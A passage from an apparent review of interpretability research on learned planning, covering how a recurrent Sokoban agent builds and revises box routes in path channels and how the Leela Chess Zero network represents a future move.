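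An average of 49.3% on hard levels is still strong evidence that the agent uses the box arrows. The figure measures control over only the next push, because the researchers edited only the square where the box currently stood. They also lost control of the box when they stopped editing. In one nearly empty level, they steered a box along a roundabout route for four steps, and the agent switched to a shorter route once they stopped. The researchers suspect that the unedited squares still held contradictory information. Whatever the cause, the network keeps recomputing its plan as it plays instead of just following a stored one.

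Edits meant to change the agent's direction succeeded in over 90% of Bush and colleagues' levels but in only 7.1% of Taufeeque and colleagues' cases. Part of the gap arises because Bush and colleagues also blocked the short path at every step. The levels matter too. In Bush and colleagues' handcrafted levels, all the boxes lie in one region and the agent only chooses how to walk there, so the box routes give no guidance. On an ordinary level, the next push largely determines where the agent has to go. Taufeeque and colleagues saw this in small test levels and concluded that the agent prioritizes the box arrows and uses the agent arrows as secondary guidance.

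They also criticize Bush and colleagues for relying on toy levels, most of which need no long-term planning. This criticism is fair for the levels with a short and a long route. It does not apply to the corridor levels, which the agent fails because it does not look far enough ahead, or to the probe scores, which come from ordinary Boxoban levels.

### Other networks and another game

The DRC has a memory cell for each square and repeatedly makes local updates, a layout that suits Sokoban unusually well. It therefore matters whether other networks represent plans too. Both groups looked at a ResNet, which has no memory.

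Bush and colleagues trained one with 24 blocks of layers. Their probes for box directions became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and their probes for the agent's direction up to about the sixteenth. This fits the idea that the network settles the box routes before the agent's route. In four example levels, the arrows developed from block to block much as they do from tick to tick in the DRC, and in two of them they formed a successful plan by the tenth block. Steering also worked when the probe vectors were scaled up four times. It was very successful at the first block, although the probes were more accurate in later blocks. Bush and colleagues guess that the network drafts its plan in the first block and refines it afterwards. They call all of these results preliminary.

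In the nine-block ResNet of Taufeeque and colleagues, a probe that read all the blocks together scored 84.5 on box directions, almost the same as for the DRC. The probe predicted about 80% of moves 50 steps ahead. The plan did not improve as the level went on, which makes sense for a network that starts again at every move. A network can therefore represent long routes without recurrence, but recurrence lets it keep an unfinished plan and continue working on it.

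Bush and colleagues also tested two other DRCs, one with a single layer that runs nine times per step and one with nine layers that run once per step. Both represented the two concepts and responded to steering. In the nine-layer network, edits to the box routes worked far better at the sixth layer than at the eighth, even though the probes were slightly more accurate at the eighth.

The evidence from a second game is much weaker. In Mini PacMan, the agent eats food in a 13×13 maze while ghosts chase it, and a power pill lets it eat the ghosts for 20 turns. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on this game and found little sign that it represented agent approach direction, the concept that had worked in Sokoban. Probes could, however, decode which squares the agent would visit within the next 16 steps. The decoded squares tended to form connected paths, often leading to a pill or an edible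 ghost. In their conference slides, Bush and colleagues describe this as forward planning with a changing horizon. That may be right, but they chose the concept after others had failed, the scores were fairly low, and they report no steering experiments for this game. A network that represented only where the agent would probably be soon might give similar results.

### Whether the agent searches

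The two groups agree that the Sokoban agent has a plan, acts on it and improves it with time, but they disagree about how it arrives at the plan. Bush and colleagues think the process strongly resembles parallel bidirectional search, which works forwards from the starting point and backwards from the goal until the two meet. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude, with low confidence, that the agent does not search in their stricter sense, which requires choosing between competing plans.

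The case for search rests mainly on the pictures of growing and changing arrows. These show the network producing partial routes and dropping some of them for what look like good reasons. But the "parallel" routes in these pictures mostly belong to different boxes, so they are parts of one plan and do not compete with each other. The network also drops routes for simple reasons, either because they are impossible or because they clash with another box's route. Neither reason requires the network to estimate how good a plan is.

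The case against search rests on two results. Taufeeque and colleagues found only a weak relation between thinking time and the work that the A\* search program does on the same level, and they did not find a value for each plan. To look for such values, they trained probes to predict the network's own value output. Probes that read the whole board at once explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variance, depending on the layer, but the researchers think these probes were probably just counting the squares that the agent was going to step on, since the number of remaining steps almost determines the value. Probes that read one square at a time explained 41.0% to 79.2%, and the researchers saw no pattern in them that matched the values of different plans.

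This is a weak null result, because the probes learned to predict a single number for the whole position. The value of one candidate route would be a different quantity, and the agent's behavior provides no labels for training a probe to predict it. Taufeeque and colleagues say that the network may search with a different heuristic, and that the rest of their evidence is compatible with search. They also found a level in which another route later replaced the decoded route for one box, but no case in which the network held two complete plans at once.

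A fairly simple process would fit the observations on both sides. Suppose arrows spread outwards from boxes and backwards from targets at about one square per tick, and the network erases arrows that run into an obstacle or use a target needed for another box. Routes would grow from both ends, improve with time and change when blocked. The agent would also tend to find short routes without comparing lengths, because short routes join up first. Once a route had joined up, the network might well miss a shorter one that opened later, as it did in two of the five examples with a vanishing wall. Bush and colleagues could reasonably call this process a search, since it evaluates and revises routes, but it would not meet Taufeeque and colleagues' definition, because it does not select a plan for having the highest value.

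To show search in this stricter sense, an experimenter would need levels in which the network represents two workable routes for the same box at once and then drops the worse one, even when it completed that one first.

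## How the Sokoban network builds a plan

Probing and steering show that the Sokoban agent has a plan and acts on it, but not how its weights produce the plan. To find out, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of the same DRC(3,3) network in which Taufeeque and colleagues had earlier found a plan reaching about 50 steps ahead. They reported the work in *Interpreting learned search*, and a revised version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The two versions describe much the same mechanism, but the later one makes more modest claims about how to interpret it.

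### Path channels

Each of the network's three layers computes an output from its memory *c*:

*h* = *o* ⊙ tanh(*c*)

Here *o* is a set of numbers between −1 and 1 that the layer recomputes at every tick. The next layer takes this output, the *hidden state*, as input, and so does the layer itself one tick later. Like the memory, the hidden state has 32 numbers for each square. Each of these 32 numbers, taken across the whole board, forms a map called a *channel*, so the three layers have 96 channels in total.

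The network carries its plan from one time step to the next mostly in the hidden state *h*, rather than in the memory *c* as one would expect. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced *c* with its average value at the start of every step, performance fell by 21%, but the network solved no levels when they did the same to *h*.

The researchers then inspected all 96 channels by eye, after several automated interpretation methods had worked poorly on this network. They classed 59 as *path channels*. Twenty of these represent box movements, ten represent the agent's movements, and 29 combine several directions. A high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box will later move right from that square. Some channels use negative values for this instead, and many are offset from the board by a square or two, which the researchers corrected for. The probes in the earlier studies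 had been adding up information from these channels.

Of the other 37 channels, eight mark the positions of targets, boxes or the agent, and eight represent the agent's next action. The researchers could not label the remaining 21.

The researchers checked the labels by using a linear regression to predict each channel's activations from features visible on the board, such as boxes and empty targets, and features describing the agent's next action and later moves. For box channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real activations, compared with 0.21 when the regression used only the visible features. For the unlabelled channels, the figures were 0.40 and 0.16. The unlabelled channels therefore also seem to contain some information about coming moves, so the count of 59 may leave out part of the plan.

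Path channels are either short-term or long-term. The researchers measured each channel's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that the channel is more active in a randomly chosen case where the move follows than in one where it does not. The short-term channels for boxes score above 95% for moves up to 10 steps ahead. The long-term channels predict later moves better than the short-term ones, up to about 50 steps ahead.

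Having both long-term and short-term channels lets the network store two plans for the same square. Suppose one box has to move right across a square, and another has to move down across it later. A long-term channel represents "down" at that square well before the first box moves. The short-term "right" channel keeps the short-term "down" channel inactive there until the first box has gone. The "right" activation then disappears, and "down" passes from the long-term channel to the short-term one. The maps that Bush and colleagues decoded could show only the next visit to each square, so their probes would have missed the plan for the second box.

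### How a route grows

The network starts a route directly from the picture of the board. The encoder's layers are linear, so the researchers could multiply their weights with those of the next layer to get a single 9×9 filter that applies to the raw colours. In a "box right" channel, such a filter activates squares a little to the right of a box and a little to the left of a target. Each route therefore begins as separate short segments, some leading away from a box or the agent and others towards a target.

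*Plan extension kernels* lengthen the segments. A kernel is a 3×3 block of weights through which one channel influences another, or itself, on neighbouring squares. Linear extension kernels copy an arrow to the next square along its own direction, with one set of weights for extending forwards from a box and another for extending backwards from a target. Turn extension kernels start an arrow in a new direction at the end of a segment. The linear kernels have larger weights, so a route tends to run straight until something stops it.

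On their own, these kernels would extend arrows past targets and into walls. The encoder and the channels that mark targets add negative values on those squares, which cancel the unwanted arrows.

The same kernels also undo dead-end routes. In this network *o* can be negative, unlike in a standard ConvLSTM, and it is strongly negative on wall squares. Since *h* is the product of *o* and tanh(*c*), a positive signal that reaches a wall becomes negative. The kernels spread negative numbers as well as positive ones, so the negative signal travels back along the segment and weakens its arrows. The researchers call this backtracking.

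Sometimes two segments give different directions for the same square, such as down and right. The short-term channels for different directions are connected by negative weights, so the stronger direction suppresses the weaker one. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a *winner-takes-all* mechanism. It does not apply to the long-term channels, which would otherwise lose plans that the network needs later.

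A small level shows how these parts work together. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from the real network.

```
# # # # # # #
# . . . # # #
# . B J p q #
# # # a # # #
# # # b # # #
# # # c # # #
# # # T # # #
# # # # # # #
```

The box B has to go one square right to the junction J and then down to the target T. Squares p and q are a dead end, and a box pushed into it could never come out. Suppose an arrow shrinks to 0.8 of its strength each time it spreads to a new square, and a wall square takes the value −1.5 once a route reaches it. This negative value spreads backwards, also shrinking to 0.8 of its strength with each square, and adds to whatever is already there.

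The encoder writes "right" on B and "down" on c, both with strength 1. The segment from the box then grows right while the segment from the target grows up through b and a.

| Round | J, right | p, right | q, right | Wall beyond q | J, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 (suppressed) |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | −1.50 | 0.51 (suppressed) |
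| 5 | 0.80 | 0.64 | −0.69 | −1.50 | 0.51 (suppressed) |
| 6 | 0.80 | −0.32 | −0.69 | −1.50 | 0.51 (suppressed) |
| 7 | 0.03 | −0.32 | −0.69 | −1.50 | 0.51 (wins) |

In round 3 the segment from the target reaches the junction, but the arrow pointing right is stronger there and suppresses it. If the agent had to act at this point, it would push the box into the dead end. By round 7 the negative signal has come back from the wall, and the arrow pointing down becomes dominant. One round later the signal reaches the box's square, where it lowers the arrow from 1 to 0.39 without reversing it. The map now shows the correct route, right once and then down four times.

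In one observed case of this kind, on a 20×20 level, a segment growing backwards from the target reached a fork and continued straight up, because the linear kernels outweigh the turn kernels. It hit a wall, turned, and hit a second wall. A negative signal then travelled back to the fork and weakened the arrow there, and the other branch grew until it met the segment from the box.

Once the box's route exists, the agent channels copy it, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind a box to push it. Their own extension kernels find the agent's path to the box. This order agrees with Bush and colleagues' inference that the network works out box routes first. The next-action channels pick out the arrow on the agent's current square and spread it over the whole board, and the final layers turn it into a move. After the move, the encoder detects the agent or box in its new position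 and erases the arrow just followed.

Once the network has completed a route, that route suppresses alternative routes. This may be why the network sometimes kept a long route after a wall was removed and a shorter one became available.

### Tests of the account

If the path channels hold the plan, the network should perform worse when they can't carry information from earlier steps. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a group of channels' activations with those the network would have produced from the previous observation alone, starting from a blank state. The channels could still contribute to short calculations but could not accumulate information over a level. This reduced the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6% when applied to the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when applied to the other 37 channels. Because there are more path channels, the researchers also tested a random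 37 of them, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

This is good evidence about where the network keeps information over time, but weaker evidence about which channels matter for the calculation within a step. The procedure would have little effect on the next-action channels because they compute their content anew at each step, yet the network cannot act without them.

The researchers also edited channels according to their labels to see whether the agent would change its action. They tested 10,000 moments from ordinary levels and counted a moment as a success if they could get the agent to take any alternative action.

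| Channels edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action, whole board | 99.7% |
| Next action, agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement together | 88.1% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% |
| *Earlier probe for boxes* | 82.5% |
| *Earlier probe for agent* | 20.7% |

The near-perfect scores at the top are unsurprising, because those channels represent the action the agent is about to take. For box movement, editing the labelled channels works only slightly better than editing along the earlier probe's direction, and the margins of error (about two percentage points each way) overlap. Both scores are best-case figures. The improvement for agent movement is much larger. Taufeeque and colleagues think that score would have been even higher if they had left out moments when the agent was pushing a box, since the agent channels have no influence then.

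To test backtracking, the researchers returned to the 20×20 level and made the negative values near the second wall positive. Instead of abandoning the branch, the network drew a route straight through the wall. They repeated the edit on 512 levels, at moments when an arrow lost more than half its strength in one step after a neighbouring square had turned negative. The edit prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, such as competition between directions.

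In this test, making a negative value positive removes a signal that would weaken the neighbouring arrow, but it also adds one that strengthens the arrow through the extension kernels. The added signal alone might explain why the arrow survived. Setting the value to zero would have separated the two effects.

To test the winner-takes-all mechanism, the researchers built a level in which a box can reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down. Both routes are visible on the map by the second tick, but only one is left at the box's square by the end of the second time step. When the researchers set the kernels connecting the "box down" and "box right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. This directly shows that these weights cause the network to settle on one route, though in a level designed for the purpose.

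### Repairing the network on larger boards

A harder test of the account is whether researchers can use it to explain a failure and devise a repair. The network trained only on 10×10 boards. Its recurrent layers can run on a board of any size but its final layers cannot, so on larger boards a small probe from the earlier study reads off the next action instead. With the probe, the network solves versions of a zigzag level up to 15×15 but not larger ones. It also solves the 20×20 level with the dead end but not the 30×30 and 40×40 versions.

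The channel maps show that arrows weaken as a segment grows, and after 10 to 15 squares they are too weak to extend it further. Segments on the training boards seldom need to be longer than that. Giving the network more time would not help once the signal has become too weak, but larger weights might.

Taufeeque and colleagues therefore multiplied by 1.2 all the kernels through which the hidden state updates itself. The altered network solved zigzag levels up to 25×25 and the dead-end level up to 40×40. With a factor of 1.4, its plan on the 40×40 level got stuck in a loop and could not backtrack, and activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically. (The main text of the 2026 version gives 1.4 as the factor that solves the 40×40 level, but its appendix agrees with the figures here.)

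The repair supports the account, since the researchers used the maps to work out what was going wrong and fixed it by changing one number. But they also scaled many kernels other than the plan extension kernels. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well, which suggests that something outside the labelled mechanism also helps maintain long routes.

### What the account leaves out

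The diagrams of extension kernels show averages over many channels. The appendix of the first version also shows individual kernels connecting one "box down" channel to another, and according to its captions, most of them lack the idealized pattern. This does not refute the account, because a mechanism can work through the sum of many irregular parts, but the network is less regular than the diagrams suggest.

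Some behaviour remains unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves a second, and then returns to the first to save walking, but the researchers do not know how it decides when to switch. Changing the shape of an obstacle or moving the agent by one square can alter the chosen plan for no apparent reason. Segments also tend to grow towards boxes and targets rather than in every direction, but only when the two ends are within 10 to 15 squares of each other. The unlabelled channels seem to matter more on difficult levels, and the researchers call them heuristics because they have no better description.

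The first version covered a single trained network and argued that others would be similar because several groups had trained DRCs with much the same abilities. In the 2026 version, Taufeeque and colleagues added a replication on four more training runs, so the findings are less likely to be an accident of one run. All of these networks are still DRCs playing Sokoban, and a transformer or a ResNet could have learned something quite different.

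### Does the network evaluate its plans?

In their 2024 study, the researchers found no case in which the network held two complete plans at once. The level with two equally good routes suggests that the network can represent competing routes for one box and select between them. Whether this counts as search in the strict sense depends on what determines which route is selected.

Taufeeque and colleagues took a level with two routes to a target, one of 13 squares and one of 7, and wrote both into the network's starting hidden state, each stopping two squares short of the target. The network extended both routes to the target. The longer one had a higher activation when it got there, which the researchers attribute to the linear extension kernels, and it suppressed the shorter one. When the longer route started three squares short and the shorter one two, the shorter route won.

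The network therefore favours whichever route connects sooner and more strongly, without comparing the routes' lengths. On an ordinary level this is usually the shorter route. Training penalized each step by 0.1, but the strength of the arrows does not reflect that penalty. The result comes from one level and a starting state that the network might never reach by itself. Even so, one would expect the opposite from a program that ranks finished plans by predicted reward.

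Calling these activations a value function was therefore a stretch, and the researchers moved away from it between the two versions.

| | June 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title promises | a transition model and a value function | a mechanistic description of planning |
| Extension kernels | form a transition model | represent part of a learned transition model |
| Path-channel activations | store the plan and are analogous to a value function | store the plan |
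| Overall algorithm | has analogues of the parts of classic bidirectional search | is bidirectional and "planning-like" |

The entries below the titles come from the two abstracts. Taufeeque and colleagues' 2026 abstract does not mention a value function. It still describes pruning, but as removing "the last few steps" of a route, after which an alternative can emerge.

A full transition model takes a game state and an action, and returns the next state. The extension kernels contain one piece of this, the rule that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right. They process each box separately, so they do not predict a whole board on which one box has moved and now blocks another.

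The path channels resemble a value function in some ways, because their activations carry unfavorable information back from obstacles and determine which route survives. But nobody has shown that an arrow's strength tracks expected reward, and the experiment with the two routes counts against it. The claim has not disappeared entirely, since the body of the 2026 version still compares the activations with a value function, while listing differences between the two. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, concludes that the network has "sort of a value function" and calls the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer.

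The evidence supports a limited kind of evaluation. The network extends a route, detects that it runs into a wall, and withdraws it, so it predicts whether a route is feasible before the agent acts. This meets the definition of planning that Bush and colleagues use. It only partly meets the stricter definition of search, because the network generates competing routes but chooses between them by a strength that depends on how each route grew. No experiment has shown the network abandoning a finished, workable route because another would earn more reward.

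## Look-ahead in the chess network of Leela Chess Zero

The Sokoban agent can carry an unfinished plan from one time step to the next, but the network of Leela Chess Zero has to choose its move in a single forward pass. Jenner and colleagues nevertheless found evidence of look-ahead in the network by testing it on puzzles where the best move works only because of a later one.

In the paper's example puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. The capture moves the pawn off the h-file, and White's rook then goes from d4 to h4 and gives mate. Each player's turn counts as one move, so the knight's move is the first, the capture is the second and the rook's move is the third.

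### The network and its training

The Leela Chess Zero project trains its networks on a central server, using games of self-play generated on community members' computers, according to *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023). Jenner and colleagues took the strongest network the project officially supported when they began and ran it without the search program. "Leela" below refers to this network alone.

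Leela is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Leela keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, and every layer updates these lists. After the last layer, Leela scores each move using only the numbers for its *source* square, which the piece leaves, and its *target* square, where the piece lands.

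This layout lets an experimenter change what the network stores at one square without changing the other 63. It also suggested that if the network scores the current move from that move's own squares, it might store information about later moves on those moves' squares too.

Squares exchange information through attention. Each layer has 24 attention heads, and in each head every square receives a weighted sum of information from all 64 squares. Each head therefore has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, called attention entries, which it computes anew for each position. The network's 360 heads have about 1.5 million entries in total.

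The original network receives the seven previous positions as well as the current one, so an experimenter who moved a piece would have to invent a matching history. Jenner and colleagues avoided this by training the network a little further, until it played equally well from the current board alone.

Leela's developers trained it by supervised learning on games that an earlier network had played with Monte Carlo tree search, whereas the Sokoban agent learned from reward. The targets are of the same kind as AlphaZero's. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) specify that each move's target probability is its share of the search's visits. If the search made 600 visits in the example position and 540 of them went to the knight's move, the target for that move would be 90%. Six hundred is a realistic number. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*,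 Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained a newer relative of Leela on 500 million games and report that the network that played them searched 600 nodes per move.

The target for the first position does not include the rook's move to h4. That move affects the target only because the search found the mate and so kept returning to the knight's move. The position after the capture can occur in the training data with its own target, which teaches the network to give checkmate when it can do so in one move.

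Leela is not model-free in the way the Sokoban agent is, because its training targets came from a planner. Look-ahead in Leela would show that a transformer can compress part of a search into one forward pass, but not that a chess network trained only on wins and losses would learn to do the same.

### Selecting the puzzles

To find positions where Leela was especially likely to look ahead, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess. Each puzzle had one clearly best first move and a principal variation (the best line of play for both sides) of at least three moves. They compared Leela with Little Demon 2, a much weaker convolutional network from the same project with only 390,000 parameters, and kept the puzzles that met three conditions.

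| Network | Move | Probability the network gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker network | Each of the player's moves | At most 10% |
| Leela | Each of the player's moves | At least 50% |
| Weaker network | The opponent's first reply | At least 50% |

The first condition removes puzzles that simple pattern matching can solve, and it accounts for most of the excluded puzzles. The second is needed because the methods test for a known line, and when Leela fails a puzzle, it may be following any of many wrong lines. The third ensures that the opponent's reply is obvious, since otherwise the best third move would depend on which reply the opponent chose.

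The filter left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set. In 83% of these, compared with 47% of the original set, the second move lands on the same square as the first, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. Nearly all the results below are stronger in puzzles of this kind.

According to the paper, the researchers set the thresholds by looking at puzzles and did not tune them on the results of their experiments. But they decided to filter because of early results. In a blog post about the work, Jenner writes that the effects in unfiltered puzzles were noisy and often small, and became cleaner once the team discarded puzzles the weaker network could solve. The filtering does not undermine the experiments, because it uses only the networks' outputs and cannot by itself make one square inside Leela more important than another. It does limit how far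 the results generalize. Jenner adds that, anecdotally, the mechanisms are much less prevalent in random positions.

### Selecting the altered positions

For activation patching, the researchers needed a second version of each puzzle in which the winning move no longer works. They generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square, with one change in each candidate. They kept a candidate only if

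1. Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10%,
2. the weaker network's log odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2, and
3. Leela's evaluation of the position did not improve by more than a small margin.

The second condition excludes obvious changes, such as a new enemy pawn that attacks the square where the piece lands. The third excludes changes that leave the original move sound but make another move much better, for example by putting the enemy queen where the player can take it. From the candidates that passed, the researchers chose the one that changed the weaker network's move probabilities least overall.

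In the example, the change is on h6, between h4 and the black king on h8. A pawn there would block the rook's check and make the knight's move a mistake, but only because of what happens two moves later.

Leela has about 280 times as many parameters as the weaker network, so it might respond to such changes by using a larger set of learned patterns, without looking ahead. The evidence for look-ahead therefore has to come from where in the network the effects appear.

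### The square where the third move lands

Jenner and colleagues patched one square in one layer at a time and measured how far the log odds of the correct first move fell.

In the example, the largest effect is at h6 in the early layers, at h4 in the middle layers and at g6 in the late layers. The effects at h6 and g6 were predictable, because the input differs only at h6 and the final score for the knight's move depends directly on the numbers at g6. Nothing in the architecture requires h4 to matter, since the rook has not moved there yet and the score for the knight's move does not depend directly on the numbers there.

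The same sequence appears on average over the whole set. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowers the log odds of the correct move by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's target, the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. This comparison is demanding because the third move's target was chosen in advance, while the comparison square was whichever of the 61 had the largest effect in that puzzle.

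The effects on individual puzzles vary a lot around the average. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, an interview by Daniel Filan, Jenner says that the effects tend to be large where they occur, but that some puzzles show none, even after the filtering. The team looked at some of those puzzles and could often explain the missing effect, though he grants that readers may not find these explanations convincing.

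The patching result shows that information about whether the first move works passes through the square where the third move will land. This is some evidence of look-ahead, because a rule of thumb could have connected h6 to g6 directly. But patching alone cannot show whether the numbers at h4 represent the rook's future move or something about the present position.

### A head that connects the third move to the first

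The largest effect shifts from h4 to g6 at around layer 12, so something there should move information from one square to the other. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head in turn, and the twelfth head in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other.

In the example, the relevant entry in this head is the one through which g6, the target of the first move, receives information from h4, the target of the third. In other puzzles, it is the entry that links the corresponding two squares. This entry is the largest of the head's 4,096 in 29.8% of the puzzles, compared with about 0.02% if the largest entry fell at random. The researchers describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one.

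When the researchers set this single entry to zero, the correct move lost over 1.5 in log odds in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect. General damage to the network would not explain why one number out of about 1.5 million can matter this much.

In most puzzles, however, the fall was smaller than 1.5, so Leela must often move the information by routes other than this head or manage without the information. The result also depends on the first move being a sacrifice, where the opponent captures the piece that just moved. In the 17% of puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square, removing the other 4,095 entries does more damage than removing the single one. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the head may do something else in those positions, although it seems to matter less there.

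The head provides some evidence that Leela doesn't have a separate rule for each tactical pattern. The same entry links the first and third moves in puzzles with different pieces on different parts of the board, which suggests a shared mechanism. In the discussion under his post, Jenner says the attention heads are his main evidence for such a mechanism, and he places Leela somewhere in the middle between simple pattern recognition and a fully general algorithm.

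### Heads that follow the movement of a piece

If Leela uses the rook's future move to h4, it must also compute what a rook would do there. Jenner and colleagues looked for this computation in *piece-movement heads*, in which squares attend mainly to squares one move away for a particular type of piece. They inspected attention patterns in random positions and found 22 heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, spread fairly evenly over the layers.

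Most heads in the newer network that Monroe and Chalmers studied are similar, and they keep their pattern even when the corresponding piece is no longer on the board. If Leela's heads work the same way, a rook head could pass information between h4 and h8 before any rook reached h4, which is what look-ahead would require.

To test whether Leela uses the heads for this purpose, Jenner and colleagues blocked information from leaving the third move's target square through the heads for the piece that makes that move. In the example, they would set to zero every entry in the 29 rook heads that carries information from h4 to another square, except the entries leading to d4, where the rook starts. The network could then still represent the move but should lose information about its consequences, in this case the mate.

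The log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking a random square, or the same square in heads for other types of piece, had little effect. The experiment used only puzzles whose principal variation continues beyond the third move, so that there were consequences left to work out. The example ends in mate on the third move, so it was not among the puzzles tested.

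The 60% is not directly comparable with the 10% for L12H12. When the piece is a rook, this experiment removes more than 1,800 attention entries across the whole network, while the L12H12 experiment removes one. Jenner and colleagues point out that the entries also carry information unrelated to look-ahead. For example, a rook head can help detect that an enemy rook attacks h4 now. The controls show that both the square and the type of piece matter, but a random square is usually less important to the position than the one where the decisive move lands. A control using an equally important square outside the coming line would have been more informative.

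### Reading the third move from the activations

The third line of evidence is a probe that tries to read the third move from Leela's activations. The Sokoban probes read a label from the activations at a single square, whereas this one compares two squares. Jenner and colleagues modelled it on the calculation by which L12H12 sets its attention weights. If *h*(*y*) stands for the 768 numbers at square *y* after a given layer, *t*₁ for the first move's target and *t*₃ for the third move's target, the probe's prediction is

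Pr(*t*₃ = *y* | *t*₁) = softmax over *y* of [ *h*(*y*)ᵀ *U*ᵀ *V* *h*(*t*₁) + *c* ]

The matrices *U* and *V* and the bias *c* are learned. Each matrix reduces the 768 numbers at a square to 32. The probe multiplies the two lists of 32 entry by entry and adds up the products to get a score for *y*. It scores all 64 squares this way, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The formula is *bilinear*, meaning that the score is linear in the numbers at either square when those at the other are fixed.

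In the example, the researchers give the probe the square where the first move lands, g6, which they can take from Leela's output. The prediction is correct if h4 gets the highest score. A second probe of the same form then starts from h4 and predicts the square the piece comes from, which is d4.

Jenner and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy mostly rose through the layers and peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same type of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. The paper sometimes describes the 92% as accuracy in predicting the third move, but its results section gives the figure for the target square. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the analysis on 23,601 puzzles selected by the same criteria and found 90% accuracy.

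A random guess among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so even the random network passes on some useful information about the board. Training made the third move much easier to decode, but this does not show that Leela represents it as a future move. The probe has about 49,000 weights, compared with 160 for the one-square probes in Sokoban, so it could combine facts about the current position, such as which squares near the king are undefended. In puzzles with an obvious reply and one strong continuation, such facts might often be enough to identify the square.

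Steering largely settled this for the Sokoban agent, but it has not worked for Leela. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often makes Leela play badly, but that other arbitrary changes do similar damage. The team had no result in which adding a direction from the probe made Leela choose a different move. Jenner said he would be "pretty worried" about any claim about the mechanism based on the probe alone.

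The case for look-ahead rests on the probe and the interventions together. Both point to the third move's target square, and both place its connection to the first move at about the same depth in the network. Unrelated heuristics could produce either result alone, but they would be unlikely to produce two results that agree this closely.

The researchers also measured how the interventions changed Leela's estimated chance of winning, and found broadly the same effects. When they removed the information about the third move, the estimate fell, as one would expect if Leela no longer detected the win. The interventions therefore affect more than the choice of move. However, this result is not independent confirmation, because the estimate and the move probabilities come from the same 15 layers.

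### What the experiments leave open

Jenner and colleagues looked for only one line of play in each puzzle, and they do not claim that Leela compares several. Their results also do not show whether Leela starts from an attractive mate on h4 and works back to a move that prepares it, or starts from the knight's move and evaluates it by what could follow. Jenner told Filan about an unpublished test on positions with two winning first moves. Intervening on one of the moves left Leela's evaluation high, while intervening on both lowered it by more than the two separate effects combined. That would fit a network that registers two ways to win, but the team tried it on only a few positions and did not find a way to test it systematically.

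The evidence for look-ahead does not extend to the opponent's reply. In the example, the rook can give mate only because the pawn has left the h-file, so a network that worked through the line move by move would need to represent the pawn's capture. Yet the researchers found no sign that the second move's square matters in the way the third's does. In most of the puzzles, the first and second moves share a square, so their effects could not be separated, but in the remaining puzzles the effect of the second move's square was small. The researchers suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much computation, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply does not make the first move any worse. The method may also be partly responsible, because patching removes only information that differs between the two positions, and there is little to remove if the same capture is the best reply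 in both.

The experiments also do not show what algorithm Leela uses. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues could trace a route as it grew from square to square and explain which weights extended it. In Leela, Jenner and colleagues found one attention head that often connects two moves and a group of heads that probably help to work out consequences, but they did not explain how the network arrives at the third move. They expect that many other heads are involved.

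It is also unclear whether the network looks ahead in the positions the filter removed. Jenner guesses that it always does so to some extent, because it would have difficulty switching look-ahead off, but that this has little influence where heuristics already give the right answer. If so, ablating look-ahead in an ordinary position would change little, and these methods would miss it. The researchers also note that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly.

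In later work, Cruz (2025) extends the analysis to longer lines and alternative moves in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, and Sandmann and colleagues study puzzles in which Leela finds the solution in its middle layers but then plays a different move. A forum essay, *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), rejects the conclusion that the network has learned a look-ahead algorithm. A commenter on Jenner's post questions the same conclusion, arguing that a network that only recognized patterns several moves long would also need to store information at h4.

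## How far the chess network looks ahead, and whether it searches

Jenner and colleagues looked for one future move on one line of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Diogo Cruz applied their patching, probing and ablation methods to the same network, Leela, to find out how far along a line the evidence of look-ahead extends and whether the network works on more than one line.

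### Further along the line

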